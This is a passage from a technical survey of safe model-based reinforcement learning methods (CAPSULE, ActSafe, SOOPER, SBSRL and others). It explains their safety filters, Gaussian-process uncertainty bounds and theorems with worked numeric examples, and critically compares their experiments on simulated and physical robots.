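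To keep the system safe throughout training, the filter also needs a controller that keeps the system safe around its starting states, and enough data from that controller for the model to be certain there. The model must then improve steadily, so that the region where it is certain never shrinks. Frauenknecht and colleagues outline a proof that, under these conditions and with a suitable planning scheme, a plan satisfying the constraints always exists. But the second assumption in the list rules out errors that all the networks share, and the filter cannot check for them.

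In one experiment, Frauenknecht and colleagues gave the filter the true constants for CartPole and simulated the real system 100,000 times. Every trajectory stayed inside the predicted tube, as the theorem requires. The version they used for training is simpler. It has no feedback controller and ignores how certainty varies across the width of the tube. It also adds up noise as if it were independent and normally distributed, instead of assuming the worst case at every step. If a disturbance is at most 0.01 and $F = 1$, the worst case after 10 steps is 0.10, whereas independent disturbances typically add up to about 0.03. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

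The simplified UPSi ran inside MBPO on the pendulum, cart and drone tasks from X-MPSC, with eight runs per method. Its returns were similar to those of X-MPSC, ordinary MBPO and SAC. Compared with X-MPSC, it had substantially fewer violations, especially on the cart and the drone, but it changed the policy's action more often. It also found a valid plan more often. The paper shows the results as curves, without a table of counts. The drone has 12 state variables and 4 controls, fewer than Walker's 17 and 6, and slow computation is still one of the method's main limitations.

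### CAPSULE and a model that never changes

CAPSULE, by Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, looks only one step ahead. It relies on a control barrier function $h(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. An action is allowed if $h$ falls by no more than a fraction $\alpha$ in one step:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t).$$

If the speed limit is 2 and the current speed is 1.5, a natural choice for $h$ is the difference, 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $h$ must be at least 0.4 after the next step, so the robot may accelerate to at most 1.6 in that step and can approach the limit only gradually.

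This works if a permitted action always exists, which depends on the choice of $h$. For the braking car, the distance to the wall would be a bad choice. At 20 metres per second the car covers 2 metres per step, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the rule doesn't require braking until the wall is 20 metres away, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. A good $h$ would have to account for the braking distance, so the engineer would need to know much of what Dyna-SAuR learns.

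CAPSULE predicts the next state with an ensemble that Narava and colleagues train on 1 million recorded transitions and then freeze. They train the model separately from the policy because earlier work found that learning control-affine models online can be unstable. The policy learns without a model, from real transitions only. If no action satisfies the rule, the filter allows a small breach at a high penalty. Another network learns to predict the filter's corrections, so that the filter needs to correct less over time.

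The safety margin is a multiple of the ensemble's average predicted noise and does not include the disagreement between networks. In the example of five networks that predicted speeds from 0.4 to 2.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, a margin of two standard deviations would cover 1.0 to 1.4, which includes only one of the five predictions. The printed formula subtracts the margin from the predicted state. For an upper speed limit, that makes the robot look slower and therefore safer, so the program presumably handles the sign differently.

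The tests used Safety Gymnasium's speed limits on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah in MuJoCo, with a million real steps and five runs. CAPSULE had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, all with cost limits of zero. Its returns were broadly comparable to theirs, although TRPO-Lagrangian got higher ones on Hopper and Walker by breaking the speed limit more often. All the published results come from test episodes after each update, so they show how safe the policy was at each stage of training but do not count violations during exploration, which the filter is supposed to prevent.

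### Settings and starting data

| | Dyna-SAuR | UPSi | X-MPSC | CAPSULE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real share of the policy's data | Mixed, no fixed share (filter: 0%) | Mixed, as in MBPO | 10%, or 100% on the drone | 100% |
| How far the model looks ahead | Until failure, uncertainty or too much lost information | One plan per action | Plans of 4 to 9 steps | 1 step |
| Rule for trusting the model | Entropy below a threshold | Gain above a threshold | All five tubes within the constraints | Margin for predicted noise |
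| Model refresh | Every 40,000 real steps | Every episode, in theory | Every epoch | Never |
| "Real" environment | CartPole, MuJoCo Walker | Pendulum, cart, drone | Pendulum, cart, arm, drone | Three MuJoCo robots |
| Data before training | 30,000 or 4 million steps | Data from a safe controller | 8,000 steps from a safe controller | 1 million transitions |

The difference in the last row affects which machines each method suits. UPSi and X-MPSC need a controller that already keeps the machine safe, at least near its starting position. Gronauer and colleagues needed only simple controllers for their four tasks, and a random policy was safe enough for the pendulum, which was too weak to reach its limits without deliberate swinging. A legged robot has no such simple controller to start from. Dyna-SAuR needs no safe controller during training, but its dataset has to be collected first. For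 Walker, that took a partly trained agent that had itself learned by trial and error.

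## Keeping every real episode safe: ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL

The filters in Dyna-SAuR and UPSi check one action or one short plan at a time, and neither method has a formal guarantee as tested. Three methods from overlapping groups at ETH Zurich limit the cost of a whole episode, and each has a proof that, under stated assumptions, this cost stays within its limit throughout training. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) allows a policy only if every plausible model of the environment predicts a cost within the limit. SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, lets the agent explore until its model predicts trouble, then hands control to a cautious policy. SBSRL, from *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tests each policy in a finite number of randomly drawn models.

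These theorems bound the expected total cost of an episode, so an occasional episode can still have a very high cost. They also hold only with high probability. If the permitted chance of error $\delta$ is 0.05, up to one training run in twenty may break the limit, and the theorems don't bound by how much.

### Models that state how wrong they can be

The proofs replace the neural network with a Gaussian process, a regression method that predicts by comparing a new input with recorded ones. Here an input $z$ is a state together with an action, and a function called the kernel, $k(z,z')$, gives the similarity of two inputs. For each state variable, the Gaussian process predicts a mean $\mu_n(z)$ and a variance

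$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}_n(z)^\top(\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n(z),$$

where $\mathbf{k}_n(z)$ lists the similarities between $z$ and the recorded inputs, $\mathbf{K}_n$ holds the similarities among the recorded inputs, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the environment's noise. Suppose $k(z,z) = 1$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.1$. With no data the variance is 1. One recorded transition at exactly $z$ reduces it to 0.09, and one with a similarity of 0.5 reduces it only to 0.77. The uncertainty therefore depends on how close the data are, whereas an ensemble's depends on whether its networks happen to disagree.

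The model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics $f^*$ satisfy $|\mu_n(z) - f^*(z)| \le \beta_n\sigma_n(z)$ for every input and every episode at once. Vignola and colleagues use

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{nT} + 1 + \ln(d_x/\delta)\big)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $T$ the number of steps in an episode. $\gamma_{nT}$, the maximum information gain, is the most that $n$ episodes of data could reveal about the dynamics. With $B = 1$, $\gamma_{nT} = 10$, four state variables and $\delta = 0.05$, the band extends 6.5 standard deviations to each side of the mean.

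The constant $B$ limits how complicated the dynamics can be, as measured by the kernel, and the engineer has to know it in advance. If the true value is larger than the chosen $B$, the band may be too narrow and the guarantee no longer holds. The theory assumes normally distributed noise. ActSafe and SOOPER also assume that the next state changes gradually with the state and action, an assumption that again fits contact poorly.

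### How ActSafe enlarges the set of allowed policies

ActSafe starts from at least one policy that the engineer already knows to be safe. Before each episode, it computes the worst-case cost of each allowed policy,

$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_n$ is the set of models that fit inside the bands from all episodes so far. It then adds any policy $\pi$ that is close enough to an allowed policy $\pi'$:

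$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d.$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit and $D$ is an upper bound on how much more $\pi$ can cost than $\pi'$, given how far their actions differ. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each policy is a target speed for a robot, the cost limit is 25, and a speed difference of 1 adds at most 50 to the cost.

| Round | Fastest allowed speed | Its worst-case cost | Room under the limit | New fastest speed |
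|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20 | 5 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 17 | 8 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 22 | 3 | 1.32 |

The worst-case cost falls in the second round, even though the robot moves faster, because data from the new speed have narrowed the uncertainty band. The safe set stops growing when the real cost, rather than uncertainty about it, brings the worst-case cost up to the limit.

An agent that only pursued reward might never collect those data. If 0.8 earned the most reward of the allowed speeds, the agent would keep running at 0.8 and learn nothing about speeds near 1.1, even if 1.3 would earn far more. ActSafe therefore has two phases. For the first $n^*$ episodes, it ignores the task and runs the allowed policy whose path through the model has the highest total uncertainty. It then pursues reward, still within the limit.

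The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost of at most $d$. After enough exploration, its final policy is also within $\epsilon$ of the best policy it can reach from the starting set by small safe steps, each of which must leave a margin of $\epsilon$ under the limit. There may be a better policy that such steps cannot reach.

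The number of exploration episodes that the theorem requires grows with $T^6/\epsilon^2$. For episodes of 1,000 steps, rewards of at most 1 and $\epsilon = 100$, that ratio alone is $10^{14}$. The policy can also change only slightly between episodes. If its cost is 5 under the limit, its actions can change by at most 0.0000005, assuming the same episode length, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and dynamics that respond one-for-one to the action. The theorem gives good reasons for the design, but nobody could run the algorithm exactly as written.

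### What the ActSafe experiments ran

The version of ActSafe used in experiments drops the distance $D$ and accepts any policy whose worst-case cost is within the limit. As and colleagues justify this by stating that the new set of accepted policies lies inside the old one, which isn't always true because a policy far from all the allowed ones can pass the new test. Safety doesn't depend on this claim, because the real cost can't exceed the worst case if the true dynamics are among the plausible models.

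The worst case is harder to find, so ActSafe estimated it by sampling. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole, it used a Gaussian process and a planner that simulated each sequence of actions several times, drawing every next state at random from the prediction. The planner treated the highest cost among these simulations as the worst case and applied a large fixed penalty to plans that exceeded the limit. ActSafe incurred no cost over ten episodes, while a version that planned with only the mean prediction broke the constraints, as did OPAX, an exploration method without safety rules. Both ended with more reward than ActSafe.

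The pendulum's cost limit was zero, which the theorem cannot cover. Normally distributed noise can push the system anywhere with some tiny probability, so no policy has an expected cost of exactly zero if any state has a cost.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of Dreamer-type world models and raises the predicted cost of each step by a multiple of their disagreement. CAP, from Ma and colleagues, adds the same kind of penalty, but in ActSafe the multiple is fixed and the user has to tune it. The policy updates use a logarithmic barrier, which adds a term like $\log(d - J_c)$ to the objective. With a limit of $d = 25$, the term is 3.0 at $J_c = 5$, 0 at 24 and $-4.6$ at 24.99, so it discourages higher costs before the policy reaches the limit, whereas a Lagrange multiplier rises only afterwards.

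As and colleagues tested this version in Safety Gym with five million real steps per run and a cost limit of 25. On every task with the Point robot, it broke the constraint much less than LAMBDA, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag and CPO, and it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. With LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian in place of the barrier, ActSafe no longer stayed within the limit throughout training, so the choice of optimiser probably explains a good part of the improvement. The barrier method's own safety proof requires unbiased cost estimates, which a learned model can't provide.

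The exploration phase mattered most where reward was rare. On three Safety Gym tasks without hints towards the goal, ActSafe earned far more reward than a version that pursued only reward, and it violated the constraint once. On a cart task with rare rewards, ActSafe found an optimal policy with 1 million exploration steps, while OPAX failed with 1 million and needed 1.25 million. As et al. explain that the safety limit kept ActSafe in a smaller region, which contained the rewarding states. Jayant and Bhatnagar found the opposite on PointGoal, where the constraint slowed the learning of the model. A safety limit probably helps exploration only when the good behaviour lies inside the safe region.

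### SOOPER's switching rule

ActSafe can't collect much reward during its first phase, and the right length for that phase must be known in advance. SOOPER removes the separate phase by using as a fallback a prior policy that is safe but performs poorly. This policy may come from a simulator or recorded data.

Before each real action, the agent computes

$$\Phi = \sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t),$$

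where the sum is the discounted cost of the episode so far. $Q_c$ is a cautious estimate of the cost that will follow if the agent takes the proposed action $a_t$ once and then leaves control to the prior policy. If $\Phi$ is below the limit $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy acts.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the agent has already incurred 10. If the cautious estimate for the next action is 12, the total is 22 and the agent may explore. Later the agent has incurred 13 and the estimate is 14, so the total is 27 and the prior policy takes over. After more episodes the model is less uncertain there, and the estimate drops to 9. The total is then 22, so the agent can explore further than before.

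The caution in $Q_c$ is again a surcharge, equal to $\lambda$ times the model's uncertainty at each step. The theorem sets

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the maximum value of the kernel. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 6.5$ and $\sigma_w = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 19,000. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would then add 19 to a limit of 25, so the prior policy would be in control almost all the time.

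Under these conditions, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves that the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof requires a prior policy whose future cost from every state is no higher than that of the best policy for the task. This is demanding because a simulator might produce a policy that drives safely from the usual starting position, but exploration can bring the car to a corner much faster than that policy has ever taken it.

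Discounting also weakens the limit late in an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 counts 5% as much as one at the start. The experiments measured undiscounted costs, a stricter criterion than the one the theorem covers.

### Learning to need the prior policy less

The agent learns its task policy in simulation, where a rollout ends as soon as the switching rule would switch to the prior policy. The final reward is a low estimate of the return that the prior policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 30 and another route would earn 50 without triggering the switch, the learner prefers the other route. Unlike Safe MBPO's penalty, this final reward does not require guessing the safety horizon. The learner can also be a standard one with no cost constraint, since the switching rule already includes that constraint.

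In simulation the agent may try anything, and it receives a bonus for reaching uncertain states:

$$\big(\gamma^t\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \sqrt{\gamma^t}\,\lambda_{\text{expand}}\big)\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|.$$

The first weight encourages finding out whether a state yields high reward, and the second encourages finding out whether it is safe. The second weight decays more slowly. At step 300 it is at 22% of its initial value, compared with 5% for the first.

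Because the agent pursues reward from the start, the researchers can bound its cumulative regret, the total reward lost by not using the best safe policy. If that policy would earn 100 per episode and the agent earns 40, 70 and 90, its regret after three episodes is 100. The theorem states that regret after $N$ episodes is at most of the order of

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain. For a smooth kernel, $\Gamma$ grows slowly, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. The power of 7/2 is still expensive, since doubling $\Gamma$ multiplies the bound by 11. ActSafe's theorem covers only the reward of the final policy and would permit any amount of lost reward before that.

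### SOOPER in simulation and on a car

The neural version replaces the Gaussian process with a probabilistic ensemble, uses the standard deviation across the networks as $\sigma_n$, and trains on simulated rollouts as MBPO does. It also learns the reward and cost functions. The two theorems require a calibrated model, and an ensemble is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

In the main comparison, the researchers trained prior policies in simulators with altered dynamics, then continued training in the original simulators, which stood in for the real environment. They used five tasks from Safety Gym, a race-car simulator and the Real-World RL benchmark (RWRL), with five runs each. SOOPER's highest measured cost during training stayed within the limit on all five tasks. No other method that stayed within the limit clearly earned more reward on any task. The other methods included SAILR, which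 also hands control to a backup policy, and two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and Primal-Dual.

Each measured cost was an average over 128 episodes. Averaging is the right way to test an expected cost, but one episode with a cost of 200 would raise the average by only 1.6.

SOOPER also stayed within the limit in two harder settings. The first was a cartpole swing-up task with three small greyscale images as input, which a pretrained network converted into features. In the second, PointGoal1, the prior policy was learned from two million recorded transitions, and SOOPER earned more reward than all the baselines that started from the same policy.

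The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the car's motors and in the camera system that tracks it make the car hard to predict. Starting from a prior policy trained in a physics simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward over five runs, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. According to the *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* project page, the researchers repeated the test with a prior policy trained on expert data from the car itself.

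### A finite number of possible worlds

No program can check every plausible model, so ActSafe and SOOPER replace the worst case with approximations or surcharges. SBSRL draws $M$ complete functions at random from the Gaussian process before training begins. Each function is a possible version of the environment, and a policy may run only if its expected cost is low enough in all of them:

$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \quad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M.$$

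The argument requires one of the drawn functions to lie within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics for every state and action. The real cost then differs from the cost in that function by at most

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the maximum cost per step. A policy that stays $\Delta_\zeta$ below the limit in all the functions therefore meets the real limit. Nobody has to know which function is the close one.

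Enough draws make a close function likely. Let $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ be the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of its mean everywhere, for one state variable. Vignola and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that the condition holds with probability $1-\delta$ if

$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

The table applies this formula with $\delta = 0.05$, $B = 1$ and $\phi(\zeta) = 2$.

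| State variables | Functions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35 |
| 2 | 444 |
| 4 | 66,000 |
| 7 | 119 million |

These numbers are optimistic, because a useful $\zeta$ has to be very small. For episodes of 100 steps, four state variables, $C_{\max} = 1$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, keeping $\Delta_\zeta$ at 1 requires $\zeta = 0.000005$. The close function would have to match the real dynamics to within a twenty-thousandth of the noise's standard deviation, so $\phi(\zeta)$ would be far above 2. Vignola and colleagues call the bound a conservative worst case and report that far fewer functions are enough in practice.

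After each episode, SBSRL clips the drawn functions to the current uncertainty band. If the model is calibrated, clipping can only move them closer to the truth, so policies that broke the safety limit under an unrealistic function may later meet it. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy SBSRL runs meets the limit. This guarantee also requires a policy that is safe, with some margin, under every model plausible at the start.

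SBSRL also replaces the exploration bonus with a constraint. The total model uncertainty along the chosen policy's path must reach a minimum, and otherwise the agent maximises reward. If the highest-reward policy already meets the minimum, the constraint has no effect. Once no safe policy can meet it, the model is accurate for all safe policies and exploration stops. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes, and that the resulting policy is nearly the best among those connected to the starting set.

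### Thirty draws and five networks

Vignola and colleagues used 30 functions in the Gaussian-process experiments to match the amount of computation ActSafe needs. Thirty draws satisfy the condition only if each has about a 10% chance of being the close one. On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best reward, while a version that applied the constraint only to the mean prediction violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that first explored for three and five episodes.

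These main experiments drew each next state independently from the Gaussian process instead of using complete functions, which is faster but not covered by the proof. If the real car always drifts slightly more to the left than predicted, a complete function can reproduce that drift over the whole episode. Independent draws err to the left at one step and to the right at the next, so the errors partly cancel and the simulated cost may be too low.

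Vignola and colleagues compared the sampling methods, with 30 samples and five runs each. On the pendulum, independent draws reached a final reward of $-185$, and complete functions drawn before training reached $-190$. Neither method violated the limit on either task. Functions redrawn after every episode violated it slightly on the cart task, by 0.006 on average. The choice hardly mattered on these two small systems, but small systems are also where errors can build up the least.

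A Gaussian process is impractical for large datasets because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. For the race car and other larger tasks, SBSRL therefore uses an ensemble of five neural networks and requires the policy's predicted cost to stay within the limit under every network. The cost critic takes the network's number as an extra input, so it learns a separate cost for each one.

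The theorem does not carry over to this version, which Vignola and colleagues call an empirical heuristic. For five independent draws to give 95% confidence that at least one matches the true dynamics, each would need a 45% chance of matching. Trained networks are not independent draws, and no formula gives the chance that any of them is close to the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues found that five networks were enough in all their neural experiments, but success on those tasks is little evidence about rare hazards missing from the data.

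In the hardware test, SBSRL drove the same kind of race car to a goal behind tyres. The car's state has 7 variables and each command has 2. The model received the last five states and commands, 45 numbers in total, to allow for delays. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and its limit of 15 permitted light contact. Over 75 episodes and three runs, SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit. A version that applied the constraint to the average of the five networks had higher costs during training.

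### The cold start

All three methods need a safe starting point. An untrained neural network cannot provide one, because its predictions are arbitrary, and so is the disagreement between several such networks. As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety from randomly initialised weights without further knowledge.

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge in the neural tests | 200,000 real steps with no safety penalty | Prior policy from a simulator or recorded data | Recorded data, 25,000 steps for the car |
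| Real share of the policy's data | 0%, as in LAMBDA | Simulated rollouts, as in MBPO | Real and simulated mixed |
| Rollout length in the theory | Whole episode | Until the prior policy would take over | Whole episode |
| Rule for trusting the model | Limit holds in the worst plausible model | Cost so far plus cautious forecast is below the limit | Tightened limit holds in every sampled model |
| Model refresh in the theory | Every episode | Every episode | Every episode |
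| "Real" environment | Pendulum, cart, Safety Gym, simulated humanoid | RWRL, Safety Gym, simulated and physical race car | Pendulum, cart, RWRL, Safety Gym, physical race car |

ActSafe's warm-up takes 4% of its five million steps, or 200 full episodes, during which the agent may do anything. As and colleagues describe it as data that a user might collect under supervision. They also tried replacing the warm-up with 300,000 steps of exploration in a simulated task, then changed the motor gearing and the damping of the floor. ActSafe adapted while staying within the safety limit, but versions without the barrier and the penalty on uncertainty did not always do so. The penalty sometimes reduced reward.

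SBSRL first trains offline on recorded data, with the exploration constraint switched off so that the policy stays near what the data cover. The resulting networks and critics then control the first real episode. The car's data came from a safe but slow policy and contained 25,000 steps, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second. Dyna-SAuR needed 4 million steps for a simulated walking robot, but a car on a flat floor doesn't fall over, and a safe driving policy already existed.
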